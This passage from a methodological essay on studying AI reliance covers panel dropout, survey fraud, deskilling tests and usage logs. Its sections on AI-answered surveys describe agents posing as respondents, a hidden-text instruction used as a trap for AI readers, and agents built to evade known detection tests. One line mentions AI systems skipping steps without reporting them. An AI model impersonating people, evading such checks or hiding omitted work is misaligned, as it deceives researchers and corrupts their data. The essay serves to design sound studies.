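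Weighting fails when people leave because of the change that the study is trying to measure. Suppose that 100 of the 800 lighter users become heavy users between the waves, so the true share rises to 30%, and that they then return at the heavy users' rate of 50%. The second wave will include 100 of the original heavy users, 50 of the new ones and 560 of the 700 people who still use AI lightly. The researchers know only what people said at the first wave. They see that 610 of the 800 lighter users came back and count each of them as 1.31 people. Their estimate is 26.6%, so they report a rise of about seven points when the real rise was ten. (Without weights they would have found 21% and missed nearly all of it.)

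Statisticians distinguish three assumptions about why answers are missing. Answers are "missing completely at random" if dropout is unrelated to anything the study measures, as when the post office loses every tenth invitation. The panel gets smaller, but dropout doesn't bias its averages. Answers are "missing at random" if, among people who gave the same earlier answers, those who left resemble those who stayed. Weighting relies on this assumption, which holds in the table above. Answers are "missing not at random" if leaving depends on something people would have reported only later, such as the new habit of the 100 people who became heavy users.

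Researchers can't tell from the data whether weighting is justified, because checking would require the missing answers. They can still calculate the lowest and highest possible shares of heavy users. In the table, the true share at the second wave would be 10% if none of the 260 people who left were heavy users by then, and 36% if all of them were. That range is too wide to be very useful, but researchers can also calculate how unusual the leavers would have to be for the reported trend to disappear, and let readers judge whether that is plausible.

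Some evidence suggests that changes in people's lives lead them to drop out of panels. In *Attrition in the Swiss Household Panel*, Voorpostel and Lipps used 11 waves of data and found that dropping out was associated with moving house and with changes in people's jobs, households and social lives. People's use of AI is also likely to change when they start a new job, so a panel on AI may lose people just when their answers would be most informative.

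### How many people stay

Long-running panels differ greatly in how many people they keep. The Dutch LISS panel started in 2007 with a random sample of 10,000 households and lends equipment to people who aren't online. By the end of January 2010, about 18% of the households that had ever taken part had left (LISS panel, 2010). The panel lost far more households at recruitment, when only 48% of those sampled joined. Understanding Society, a British household panel, includes an older general sample that has completed 15 waves and a newer one that joined at wave 14. ELSOC's *Survey Attrition* reports losses from Chile's national panel, and ALSWH's *Cohort participation and retention* reports losses from a study of Australian women.

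| Panel | Period | Share still taking part |
|---|---|---|
| LISS, households | October 2007 to January 2010 | 82% |
| Understanding Society, older sample | 15 waves | 33% |
| Understanding Society, newer sample | One wave after joining | 68% |
| ELSOC, original sample | 2016 to 2021 | 59% |
| ALSWH, women aged 45–50 | 1996 to 1998 | 90% |
| ALSWH, women aged 18–23 | 1996 to 2000 | 68% |
| ALSWH, women aged 18–23 | 2013 to 2014 | 67% |

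The panels don't all define taking part in the same way, so small differences in dropout mean little. But dropout among young Australian women who joined in 2013 was as high after one year as it was after four years among those who joined in 1996. The researchers may have recruited the two groups differently, so this doesn't prove that young people have become less patient with surveys. Faster dropout is still a concern for studies of AI use, which need young people because many of them started using AI while still in education.

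Dropout also varies by country. Understanding Society (2022) reports that it lost more people at its second wave than household panels elsewhere did. Jenkins and Van Kerm (2015), in *How does attrition affect estimates of persistent poverty rates?*, found that dropout varied substantially among the four-year samples behind the EU's poverty statistics. This can create false differences between countries. For example, two countries might each have 20% heavy AI users. If 50% of heavy users return in one country and 80% in the other, and 80% of everyone else returns in both, heavy users will make up 13.5% and 20% of the unweighted returning samples.

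Little is known about whether heavy AI users leave panels sooner. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) requested more data from 767 people who had earlier donated their ChatGPT histories. The 425 who agreed had been averaging a median of 0.252 conversations a day, compared with 0.259 for the 342 who didn't. The amount of use made no visible difference, but everyone in the comparison used ChatGPT at least weekly, so it can't show whether users leave sooner than non-users.

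### What two incomplete panels can support

In Folk and Dunn's year-long study of loneliness and chatbots, 979 of the 2,149 participants (46%) completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih. Another 466 completed three, and 704 completed one or two. Researchers need three answers from each person to separate ups and downs from the person's usual level, and plenty of participants (1,445) gave at least that many.

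Why people left the study matters more than how many did. If frequent chatbot users were more likely to leave, regardless of how lonely they were, the study would underestimate how common such use is, but its estimate of the link between use and later loneliness could still be accurate. If people left because chatbots were making them lonelier, the link would look too weak. The study is therefore better evidence about the link than about trends in use. The measured share of people using chatbots socially hardly changed, but the true share could have risen if new users tended to leave the study.

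In a much smaller study, people joined as well as left between waves. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21 participants in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Hümmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the third wave, calls the study multinational, although it recruited all 23 participants from that one campus.

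The share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52% (11 of 21) to 96% (22 of 23). This could have happened without anyone changing their habits, if the original 11 daily users stayed and 11 newcomers already used AI every day. The share who solved problems in the most common way (think, search the internet, ask ChatGPT, then work on the result) rose from 14% (three people) to 39% (nine people). By the formula for two independent samples, that rise of 25 percentage points has a margin of error of about 25 points.

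Even comparisons within the study are doubtful. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 81.0%, 66.7% and 47.8% as problems got harder, but the first three figures are consistent with 21 answers each and the last with 23, so they may not describe the same group. Hümmer and colleagues call the work an exploratory pilot and ran no significance tests. Their comparison of people's confidence with whether their answers were right is a useful trial of a method, but the results can't support a claim about a trend.

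### Keeping people and replacing those who leave

The easiest way to deal with dropout is to prevent it. Researchers trace members who move by collecting several contact details, including those of a friend or relative, and they keep inviting people who miss a wave. In the young Australian group, 8,961 women answered in 2015 and 9,007 in 2016, so some must have come back. Payments also help, especially if they bring in people who find the subject dull, because a panel on AI that relies on interest alone will tend to keep people who are enthusiastic or worried about it.

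A refreshment sample is a group of new members drawn from the same population at a later wave. It restores the panel's size and brings in people who could not have joined at the start, such as new immigrants and people who have since reached adulthood. Researchers can also compare it with the original panel to check the effects of attrition. In the earlier example, a fresh random sample would find about 30% heavy users, while the weighted panel shows 26.6%. With 1,000 new people, the margin of error on that gap is about four points, which is too wide to detect the gap in one country. Pooling five countries would reduce the margin to about two points. But people invited to join can also refuse, and the new members' answers can't show how the people who left had changed.

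Panel conditioning is a change in people's answers or behaviour caused by taking part in a panel. Someone who is asked every six months whether they check an AI's answers may start checking them. They may also learn that saying yes to "Do you use AI?" brings ten more questions, and start saying no. A panel could then show people becoming more careful or giving up AI while the rest of the population does neither.

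Comparing old members with a refreshment sample gives some idea of the effect of conditioning. Benzeval, Mhembere and Payne (2025), in *Data Quality*, compared the completeness of data from Understanding Society's new sample with that of data from continuing members. But long-standing members differ from new ones partly because the less committed have left, so the comparison mixes the effects of conditioning and attrition.

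Randomly splitting the panel can show how much repeated questioning changes people's answers. Suppose half the panel is asked at every wave whether they check AI answers, and the other half is asked only at the first and last waves. If 55% of the half asked at every wave say at the end that they check, compared with 47% of the other half, the extra questioning probably explains the eight-point difference, as long as dropout was similar in both halves.

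### How often an AI writes the answers

Someone who takes part in a study of reliance on AI can rely on AI to do it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who get help with their answers, AI agents that complete a survey when a person gives them the link, and agents that hold accounts on a survey platform and work without any human involvement. They were replying to Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had built an agent that passed standard quality checks, and they argue that running an agent in one's own survey is far easier than keeping a fake person going on a managed platform. (One of them works for Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and another used to advise it.)

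The best figures on participants who get help from AI come from Sehgal and colleagues, who matched the chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users with the times they were doing studies on Prolific. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%. Yet 68% of the users had used it at least once, and 21 users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The much higher figures from other studies are often shares of people rather than of answers. For example, *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) cites a survey in which 34% of participants said they had used AI for open-ended questions.

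People seem to under-report such help. Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study. An indirect method, in which people say how many statements on a list are true but not which ones, gave 14%, so embarrassment probably isn't the main reason for the low figure. About 63% of the workers surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had used it on a study, as in the chat records, the true figure would be at least 43%. People may forget one lapse among hundreds of studies. The 68% may also be too high, because the average worker had made over 1,700 submissions, and the AI model that classified the chats could wrongly count a worker as having used AI on a study by misclassifying just one chat.

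*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) looked for fake respondents by comparing people recruited through seven platforms with 211 people who took the same survey in person. The tests covered unnatural typing, superhuman answers to difficult questions, following instructions in transparent text that only an AI would read, and a poor score on an automated bot check. In the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one test, compared with 6% on Prolific and 41% on Amazon's MTurk.

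If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of genuine people, about 3.7% of the Prolific respondents were agents and another 2.3% were genuine people who failed. Deleting everyone who failed would then remove about two genuine people for every three agents. With only 200 respondents, Prolific's failure rate wasn't significantly different from that of the in-person group, so there may have been no agents on Prolific.

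Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found even fewer suspected cases, 11–16% on MTurk and 1% or less on the other platforms. Most of them looked more like scripted bots than chatbots. Prolific funded the study and supplied its detector, which outside researchers can't examine, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Still, both studies found that MTurk was much worse than the other platforms, so the choice of platform matters.

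Careless and dishonest respondents may still do more damage to surveys than AI. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found probable AI text in 1% of open-ended answers to a 2024 survey of 11,114 people who had signed up online, while 10% of respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station. About 7% said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions. Such answers can seriously inflate estimates of anything rare. If 3% of a sample truly can't control their use of AI and another 7% say yes to everything, the survey will report about 10%.

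Some respondents also lie about where they live. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes tests of suspicious MTurk accounts in which 96% of the respondents used Indian English names for pictured objects, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. In a cross-national study, such respondents would obscure the differences between countries that researchers are looking for.

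### The limits of detection

Detectors work best against the simplest ways of using AI to answer surveys. Wang and colleagues tested them on three surveys from before 2020, with AI answers added. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate an AI answer as more suspicious than a human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best detectors scored between 0.79 and 0.93 when the AI wrote the whole answer from the question alone. When an agent imitated a particular person throughout a survey, most scores were between 0.50 and 0.65.

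Examining all of a respondent's answers together makes agents easier to detect. The agents varied the length of their answers less than people did and skipped fewer optional questions. A detector based on such patterns scored 0.75 on average, against 0.61 for the best existing method. But when set to wrongly flag 5% of genuine respondents, it detected only 28% of the agents. It also needs several open-ended questions, whereas 53% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included help with closed questions, such as ratings and multiple choice.

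Trap questions such as the one about the space station catch careless people but not a well-instructed AI. Zhang and colleagues, for example, told their agents not to claim impossible experiences. Their five best tests caught every agent that worked alone and whose designer hadn't seen the survey, but never caught an agent whose designer knew the tests. Running that agent cost $6.23 per survey, while each survey paid only $1. Cheaper AI would weaken this financial deterrent, so researchers should keep their tests secret and change them between waves.

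Recruiting people by random sampling removes most of the financial motive for fraud. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) calculates that someone with five fake accounts on open platforms could in theory earn $30,000 a month, while a member of its own invitation-only panel could earn about $22. Random sampling protects the panel from large-scale fraud, but not from genuine members who have an AI fill in the survey because they usually fill in forms that way.

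### An error that grows with reliance

Genuine panel members who use AI to write their answers are the hardest problem for a study of reliance. Among the workers whose chats Sehgal and colleagues examined, an increase of one standard deviation in daily ChatGPT use roughly doubled the odds that ChatGPT helped with a submission, so the heaviest users are the least likely to give answers of their own.

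Deleting those answers has the same effect as dropout. Suppose that heavy users double from 200 to 400 of 1,000 people between 2027 and 2030, that the share of them who let an AI answer rises from 5% to 20%, and that a perfect detector removes them:

| | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| True share of heavy users | 20% | 40% |
| Heavy users left after deletion | 190 | 320 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 600 |
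| Measured share of heavy users | 19% | 35% |

The measured rise is 16 points instead of 20. Choosing only "high-quality" participants at the start could cause the same bias if people who often rely on AI fail the screening. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of selection for online research in general.

Keeping suspicious responses can also bias the results. Zhang and colleagues found that MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than the in-person group did, averaging 2.33 compared with 0.86. After they removed the suspicious responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer significant. AI may have made up some of the removed ratings, but others may have been accurate, since people who let AI take a survey for them presumably see little wrong with it.

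Sehgal and colleagues found no increase in AI-assisted answers between December 2022 and February 2026, even as AI use grew. But they could observe only ChatGPT use, and 76.5% of the people they studied also used another AI service at least monthly. The same people tend to give assisted answers repeatedly, so the resulting error could persist across waves of a panel.

Researchers should therefore measure AI help as well as try to remove the error it causes. They can ask at the end of each wave whether an AI helped with the answers, promise that saying yes won't affect payment, and publish results with and without the suspicious answers. To find out how far off both sets of results are, they can interview a random part of the panel in person, where people have to answer for themselves.

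## Tests of what people can do without AI

Even when people answer a survey honestly and by themselves, they may be wrong about their own skills. Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their abilities with how well they performed, and found an average correlation of only 0.29. People may find it even harder to notice that they have lost a skill by relying on AI, because someone who writes every report with an assistant never sees what they would have written alone.

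Grading people's work doesn't measure what they can do alone if they can still use AI. Suppose that Jonas copies whatever his assistant writes, and that its reports score 80 in 2027 and 90 in 2030. His scores rise by ten points even if the score he could earn alone falls from 70 to 60. To detect that decline, researchers have to test him without the AI.

### Effects within one session

Such tests can show a difference after about ten minutes of AI use. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants worked through a series of problems, some of them with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

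| Final three problems | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Trial 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Trial 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Together with failed attention checks, this rule removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, because weak participants with a chatbot could copy its answers. The remaining control group was therefore better at fractions to begin with than the remaining AI group. In the second trial, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI was available, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points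 to six.

People who had used AI also skipped problems more often, although the difference in the second trial wasn't statistically significant. They could skip without penalty, and their pay didn't depend on right answers, so some may have skipped problems they could have solved. In each trial, the gap in skipped problems was about half as large as the gap in solved ones, so lower effort could explain up to about half of the harm.

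How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who said they hadn't used it did best, at 89%, which may be because they were better at fractions. The groups had similar scores on the test beforehand, but its three easy questions couldn't distinguish people who were good at fractions from those who were very good.

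Ten minutes is too short for a skill to decline. The control group had just practised on a dozen problems while much of the AI group had not, so part of the gap between the groups comes from this difference in practice. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their trials can't show whether the gap would have lasted until the next day.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning by having 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, complete a task with a software library they didn't know. On a quiz straight afterwards, those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, although the assistant hadn't made people significantly faster. Because the library was new to everyone, the study shows people failing to learn a skill rather than losing one they already had.

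### A month of judging news with AI

Studies that last for weeks can test whether people learn from an AI's explanations. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked 67 people to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. Participants discussed each item with a chatbot, which gave them evidence and tried to correct them if they were wrong, and then judged new items alone. The AI improved their accuracy by 21% while they used it, but after four weeks their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start.

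The decline appeared only in the test right after the conversations. Participants also judged items alone before each conversation, and their accuracy on those didn't change significantly over the month. It is safer to conclude that people learned nothing lasting from the AI. The decline may mean that they became worse at spotting fakes, but they may also have grown tired or stopped trying once they could no longer use the chatbot.

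The fall in accuracy may also have come from the test items. Each test had only four new items, and these differed between phases. If the last ones happened to be harder, accuracy would have fallen even if nobody's skill had changed.

### Endoscopists before, during and after AI

Evidence over months comes mainly from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found the six-point drop in unaided adenoma detection by comparing the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI with the three months after. Once the centres had the system, they switched it on or off according to the date of the colonoscopy, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were still 31% lower in the later period.

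A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. The difference matters because a doctor might correct a habit within days but would need retraining to recover a lost skill. Data from similar centres that had not yet introduced AI could have shown whether detection fell there too (a comparison called difference-in-differences).

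A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
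| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. But the AI hadn't measurably helped the experienced doctors, and a tool that people largely ignore is unlikely to weaken their skills. The result also doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The 95% range for the change in the experienced doctors' odds of detection runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, and a 24% fall would lower their detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%.

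Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be real but temporary. If so, a test after a few weeks without AI would miss it, but the loss would still matter a great deal to a hospital whose AI system fails on an ordinary working day. A long-term study should record how recently each person used AI, and test some people straight after using it and others after a break.

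### GPS over three years and school tests over ten

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020) is the closest precedent for measuring effects over years. Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 drivers and retested 13 of them three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had a steeper decline in spatial memory. The researchers argued that a poor sense of direction hadn't led people to use GPS more, because heavy users didn't feel that theirs was worse. Self-ratings are weak evidence for this, and 13 people are too few for a firm conclusion. But studies of AI need the same design, in which people are tested without the device and then tested again after a long gap.

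The largest test of skills in the AI era is PISA, which is given to 15-year-olds and run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Peoples Gazette (2026) reported that the 2025 round tested more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, average scores in OECD countries fell by 14 points in reading and nine in mathematics between 2022 and 2025, while science scores didn't change. All three were at or near their lowest level since PISA began in 2000.

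Most of these students used AI for schoolwork. In the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, 14% said they never or almost never used chatbots for any of the four kinds of schoolwork in the questionnaire, while about one in five used them almost daily. According to Peoples Gazette, students who never used AI to draft texts or do preliminary research averaged 509 points in science, compared with 481 for those who did so daily.

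The pattern is different for using AI "to help me learn". After accounting for family background, weekly users score about the same as non-users, and both near-daily and occasional users score lower. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) described weekly users as scoring higher than all other students, including non-users. The adjustment probably explains the difference, because non-users tend to come from poorer families, and their relative scores rise when they are compared with students from similar families.

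None of these gaps shows how AI affects learning, and the OECD warns against reading them that way. Students who struggle may ask a chatbot for help more often, in which case low scores lead to AI use. AI use could also lower scores at the same time, and Hong (2026), in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, warns that near-daily use can create a negative feedback loop. For summarising texts and doing preliminary research, however, students who used AI between once a month and twice a week scored higher than those who used it twice a year or less, which would be unexpected if every use did harm.

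The average science score is further evidence that much of the gap reflects which students use AI. If near-daily use had lowered the scores of one student in five by 28 points, the average would have fallen by five or six points (0.2 × 28) unless something else had raised it. But it stayed level from 2022 to 2025, as chatbots spread.

### Declines that began before chatbots

Reading scores peaked around 2012, ten years before ChatGPT came out. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that scores fell 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics between 2015 and 2025. About half of the reading decline and more than half of the mathematics decline came before 2022. Whatever caused those earlier declines may still be lowering scores, so researchers can't attribute the whole drop since 2022 to AI.

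These results also don't rule out AI as a cause. Reading scores fell by about two points a year from 2015 to 2022 and by nearly five points a year after that, so the decline sped up as chatbots spread. It was also much larger among students from advantaged families (20 points) than among disadvantaged students (four points), and advantaged students use AI more often. But the pandemic may have had delayed effects too. The students tested in 2025 were 10 or 11 when it began, when children usually move from basic reading to harder texts.

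Some of the decline reflects how students took the test. The share of "hasty readers", who answered simple questions quickly and wrongly, rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. Scores fell most in the later parts of the test, and students in most countries reported less effort than students in earlier rounds had. This resembles the way people gave up in the study by Liu and colleagues, but AI may not be the cause, since social media or a growing dislike of tests could have the same effect.

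### Age, period and cohort

Test scores can change over the years because people grow older (age effects), because something affects everyone at a particular time (period effects), or because the people tested grew up at different times (cohort effects). Skill atrophy from AI would mostly be a period effect, because it can affect anyone who starts using AI. Never learning a skill because of AI would be a cohort effect, because it affects people who were still at school when chatbots arrived.

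PISA tests only 15-year-olds, so everyone it tested in 2025 was born around 2009. Its scores therefore can't distinguish a decline across all ages from one limited to that generation. Testing adults on the same questions would help. If 40-year-olds' reading also got worse between 2022 and 2025, schools can't be the whole explanation.

Testing several ages still leaves a mathematical problem. Suppose that researchers find these average scores for unaided writing:

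| | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| Age 25 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| Age 30 | 70 | 65 | 60 |

One explanation is that everyone loses a point a year because of AI, whatever their age. Another is that people born each year learn one point less at school than those born the year before, and that everyone also loses a point a year as they get older. Both fit the table exactly. The reason is that birth year equals calendar year minus age, so for any number k,

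k × age − k × year + k × birth year = 0.

Researchers can add this expression to any explanation without changing the scores it predicts, so more data of the same kind won't help them choose between explanations. They need outside information, such as results from tests taken before chatbots. If people's writing in the 2010s stayed level between the ages of 20 and 30, the second explanation becomes unlikely, provided that ageing still affects writing as it did then.

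Studies can better distinguish the atrophy of writing skills from never having learned them by following the same people and also testing new 20-year-olds in each wave. Atrophy lowers the scores of people who had already learned to write, whereas never learning lowers only the scores of the next group to reach 20.

### Linking one year's test to the next

To compare scores over ten years, researchers need a test that stays equally hard. Like survey questions, test questions go out of date, and they can also leak. The usual solution is to draw questions from a large stock, called an item bank. Each wave of the study includes some new questions and repeats some old ones so that its scores can be compared with those from earlier waves.

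Suppose that a test has 30 questions, and that researchers keep ten and replace 20 between 2027 and 2030:

| Average share of right answers | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The ten questions kept | 60% | 57% |
| The other 20 questions | 60% | 51% |
| Whole test | 60% | 53% |

The whole test suggests a fall of seven points, but people did only three points worse on the questions that stayed the same. To put the new questions on the same scale, researchers can use a simple model by the statistician Georg Rasch:

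ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the chance of a right answer and ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat everyone in a given year as equally able, the kept questions give ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41 in 2027 and ln(0.57 / 0.43) = 0.28 in 2030, so ability fell by about 0.12 (calculated from unrounded values). The new questions give ln(0.51 / 0.49) = 0.04 in 2030, which makes them 0.24 harder than the kept ones. People in 2027 would have got about 54% of them right. Now that researchers know how hard the new questions are, they can use some of them as links in 2033 and retire the old ones.

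A study needs many linking questions and has to keep them secret. If one of the ten leaked and its share of right answers rose from 57% to 87%, the average for all ten would return to 60% and hide the decline. Researchers should check whether any linking question has become much easier or harder relative to the rest, as they do with survey items in tests of measurement invariance.

### Practice effects

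People usually do better on a test the second time, even with new questions, because they know what to expect. In a panel, this can cancel out a real loss of skill. Researchers can measure the practice effect with a random split, as they do for panel conditioning. Suppose that a panel has 1,000 members, and that a random 500 of them take a writing test in 2027 while the rest answer only the questionnaire:

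| Average score | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested both times | 70 | 70 |
| Tested only in 2030 | – | 66 |

People who took the test for the first time scored 70 in 2027 and 66 in 2030, so unaided writing got worse by four points. The first row shows no change because practice offset this decline. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, each of these differences has a margin of error of about two points.

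Regular tests may preserve the skill they measure, because someone who has to write an essay without AI every six months gets practice that most heavy users don't. Annual tests with a few short tasks are probably safer. Comparing people who take the test repeatedly with those who take it only once shows how much difference the repetition makes.

### Which skills to test

A test can't cover everything, so researchers have to decide which losses would matter. One reason to keep a skill is that people need it to learn others. Liu and colleagues make this case for fractions, which a calculator handles easily but students need to understand before they can learn algebra. Another reason, as Ibrahim and colleagues argued, is that people need the skill to judge an AI's answers. In the OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026), Andreas Schleicher, who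 heads PISA, writes that the reading skills that matter most in the age of AI are telling fact from opinion, dealing with ambiguity and evaluating information critically. He reports that these skills are in decline. A third reason is that people may need a skill to keep control over AI, and the skills needed for that may be different.

These tests need to measure effort separately from ability. Researchers can record how long people take and count skipped questions, hasty wrong answers and carefully considered wrong answers separately. They can also pay a random half of participants for each right answer. If heavy AI users do worse than other participants only when they aren't paid, they can still solve the problems but have lost some willingness to work at them. Researchers running a cross-national study also have to make sure that no one uses AI during the test, which probably means supervising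 at least part of the sample.

A test should measure both how well people do without AI and how appropriately they rely on it, because most people will go on using it. Appropriate reliance depends on noticing when the AI is wrong. Rani and colleagues couldn't measure this because they removed the six news items that their chatbot had misjudged. A better test would give people a mix of right and wrong AI answers. Suppose ten of 40 answers contain an error. Karim flags eight of the errors and three of the 30 correct answers. Lena flags all ten errors, but also 25 correct answers. She catches more errors, but only because she distrusts nearly everything. Subtracting the share of correct answers flagged from the share of errors caught gives Karim a score of 0.70 and Lena 0.17.

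The errors in such a test will go out of date faster than ordinary questions do. A made-up book title was a typical chatbot mistake in 2023, while a system that works for hours on its own may skip a step without reporting it. Researchers can link these tasks across waves in the same way, by keeping some old errors and adding new ones.

Schools have begun to teach this kind of checking. About six in ten students in PISA said they had been asked in lessons to assess AI-generated information. Among these students, those who used AI at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher in science than those who used it less. But advantaged students are more likely to get these lessons, and taking one doesn't show that a student can spot an AI's mistakes.

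### When a lost skill is a fair trade

People have given up many skills without regret, and a fall in unaided performance isn't always a reason to use less AI. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave part of a task to a reliable tool can give more attention to the rest. An endoscopist who no longer has to search every frame for polyps might examine blind spots more thoroughly. They call this skill reallocation and compare it with the changes that followed calculators and autopilots. They consider it unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities staff need when the AI is missing or wrong.

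The colonoscopy figures allow a rough estimate of when the trade pays. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If detection without AI falls by 6.0 points, and a share s of procedures use AI, the average change is

8.1 × s − 6.0 × (1 − s).

The overall change is positive when AI assists more than 43% of procedures. AI assisted 53% of procedures (734 of 1,382) in the three months after the Polish centres introduced it, which would mean an overall gain of about 1.5 points.

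But the 8.1-point figure may overstate AI's benefit. Budzyń and his co-authors note in their reply to the letters that doctors in the trials' control groups may already have lost some skill through using AI on other patients. If they had lost the full 6.0 points, AI would raise detection by only 2.1 points above its original level. Doctors would then have to use AI in 74% of procedures to offset the lost skill, and if they used it in 53%, average detection would fall by about 1.7 points. Observational studies have often found no benefit from AI at all, which would make the net effect worse still. The same fall in unaided skill can therefore leave patients better or worse off, depending on how much AI helps and how often doctors use it.

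Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular work with the AI switched off. A long-term study should do the same, and also test how well people catch the AI's errors. If people's unaided scores fall but they get better results with AI and catch more of its errors, the trade is probably reasonable. If they also catch fewer errors, better results with AI are less reassuring, because those results depend on the AI being right.

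The argument is weaker for people who never had the skill. An experienced endoscopist who has become somewhat less vigilant can draw on decades of practice when the AI is unavailable, and may recover quickly, as the Norwegian results tentatively suggest. A trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier skill to recover, and may later have to teach others.

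## Usage logs and conversation records

Researchers who test people's unaided skills also need to know how much those people use AI and what they use it for. Usually they ask, but people answer such questions poorly. Chat and browsing histories don't depend on memory, and they can show changes too slow for the user to notice. But they leave out a lot, including most of what people do after they close the chat.

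### How well people report their own use

The best evidence on how accurate self-reports are comes from older media. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) combined studies that had both logged people's use of phones, social media and other digital media and asked them about it. Across 66 comparisons, the average correlation between reported and logged use was only 0.38. If the logs were exact, about 14% of the variation in reports (0.38²) would reflect real differences in use. Group averages were also unreliable: only three of 49 average reports came within 5% of the logged average. The other 46 split evenly between too high and too low, so no standard correction would fix them. Scales of "problematic" use correlated even less with logged use (0.25), though they are meant to measure loss of control rather than hours.

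Fewer studies have made this comparison for AI. People seem to report whether they used it more accurately than how they used it. In a trial that allowed some students to use AI, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that permission raised use by 65.9 percentage points when measured from ChatGPT accounts and by 60.9 points when measured from students' reports. But the students reported using it to draft and edit text less often than the logs showed. People also underestimate how often they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected to use it on 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%.

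Errors in self-reports may be largest for the kind of use that matters most for epistemic dependence. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 Americans to rank the ways they used ChatGPT or Claude for personal questions, then compared the rankings with their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent use. Participants tended to understate how often they asked the AI what to think or do, and to overstate how often they asked it to help them think. Some of the mismatch may have arisen because the AI that sorted their messages understood the categories differently than they did. But 51 of the 52 accepted the results as accurate when they saw them.

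Such errors can hide a real effect. If they are random, the slope that researchers find is

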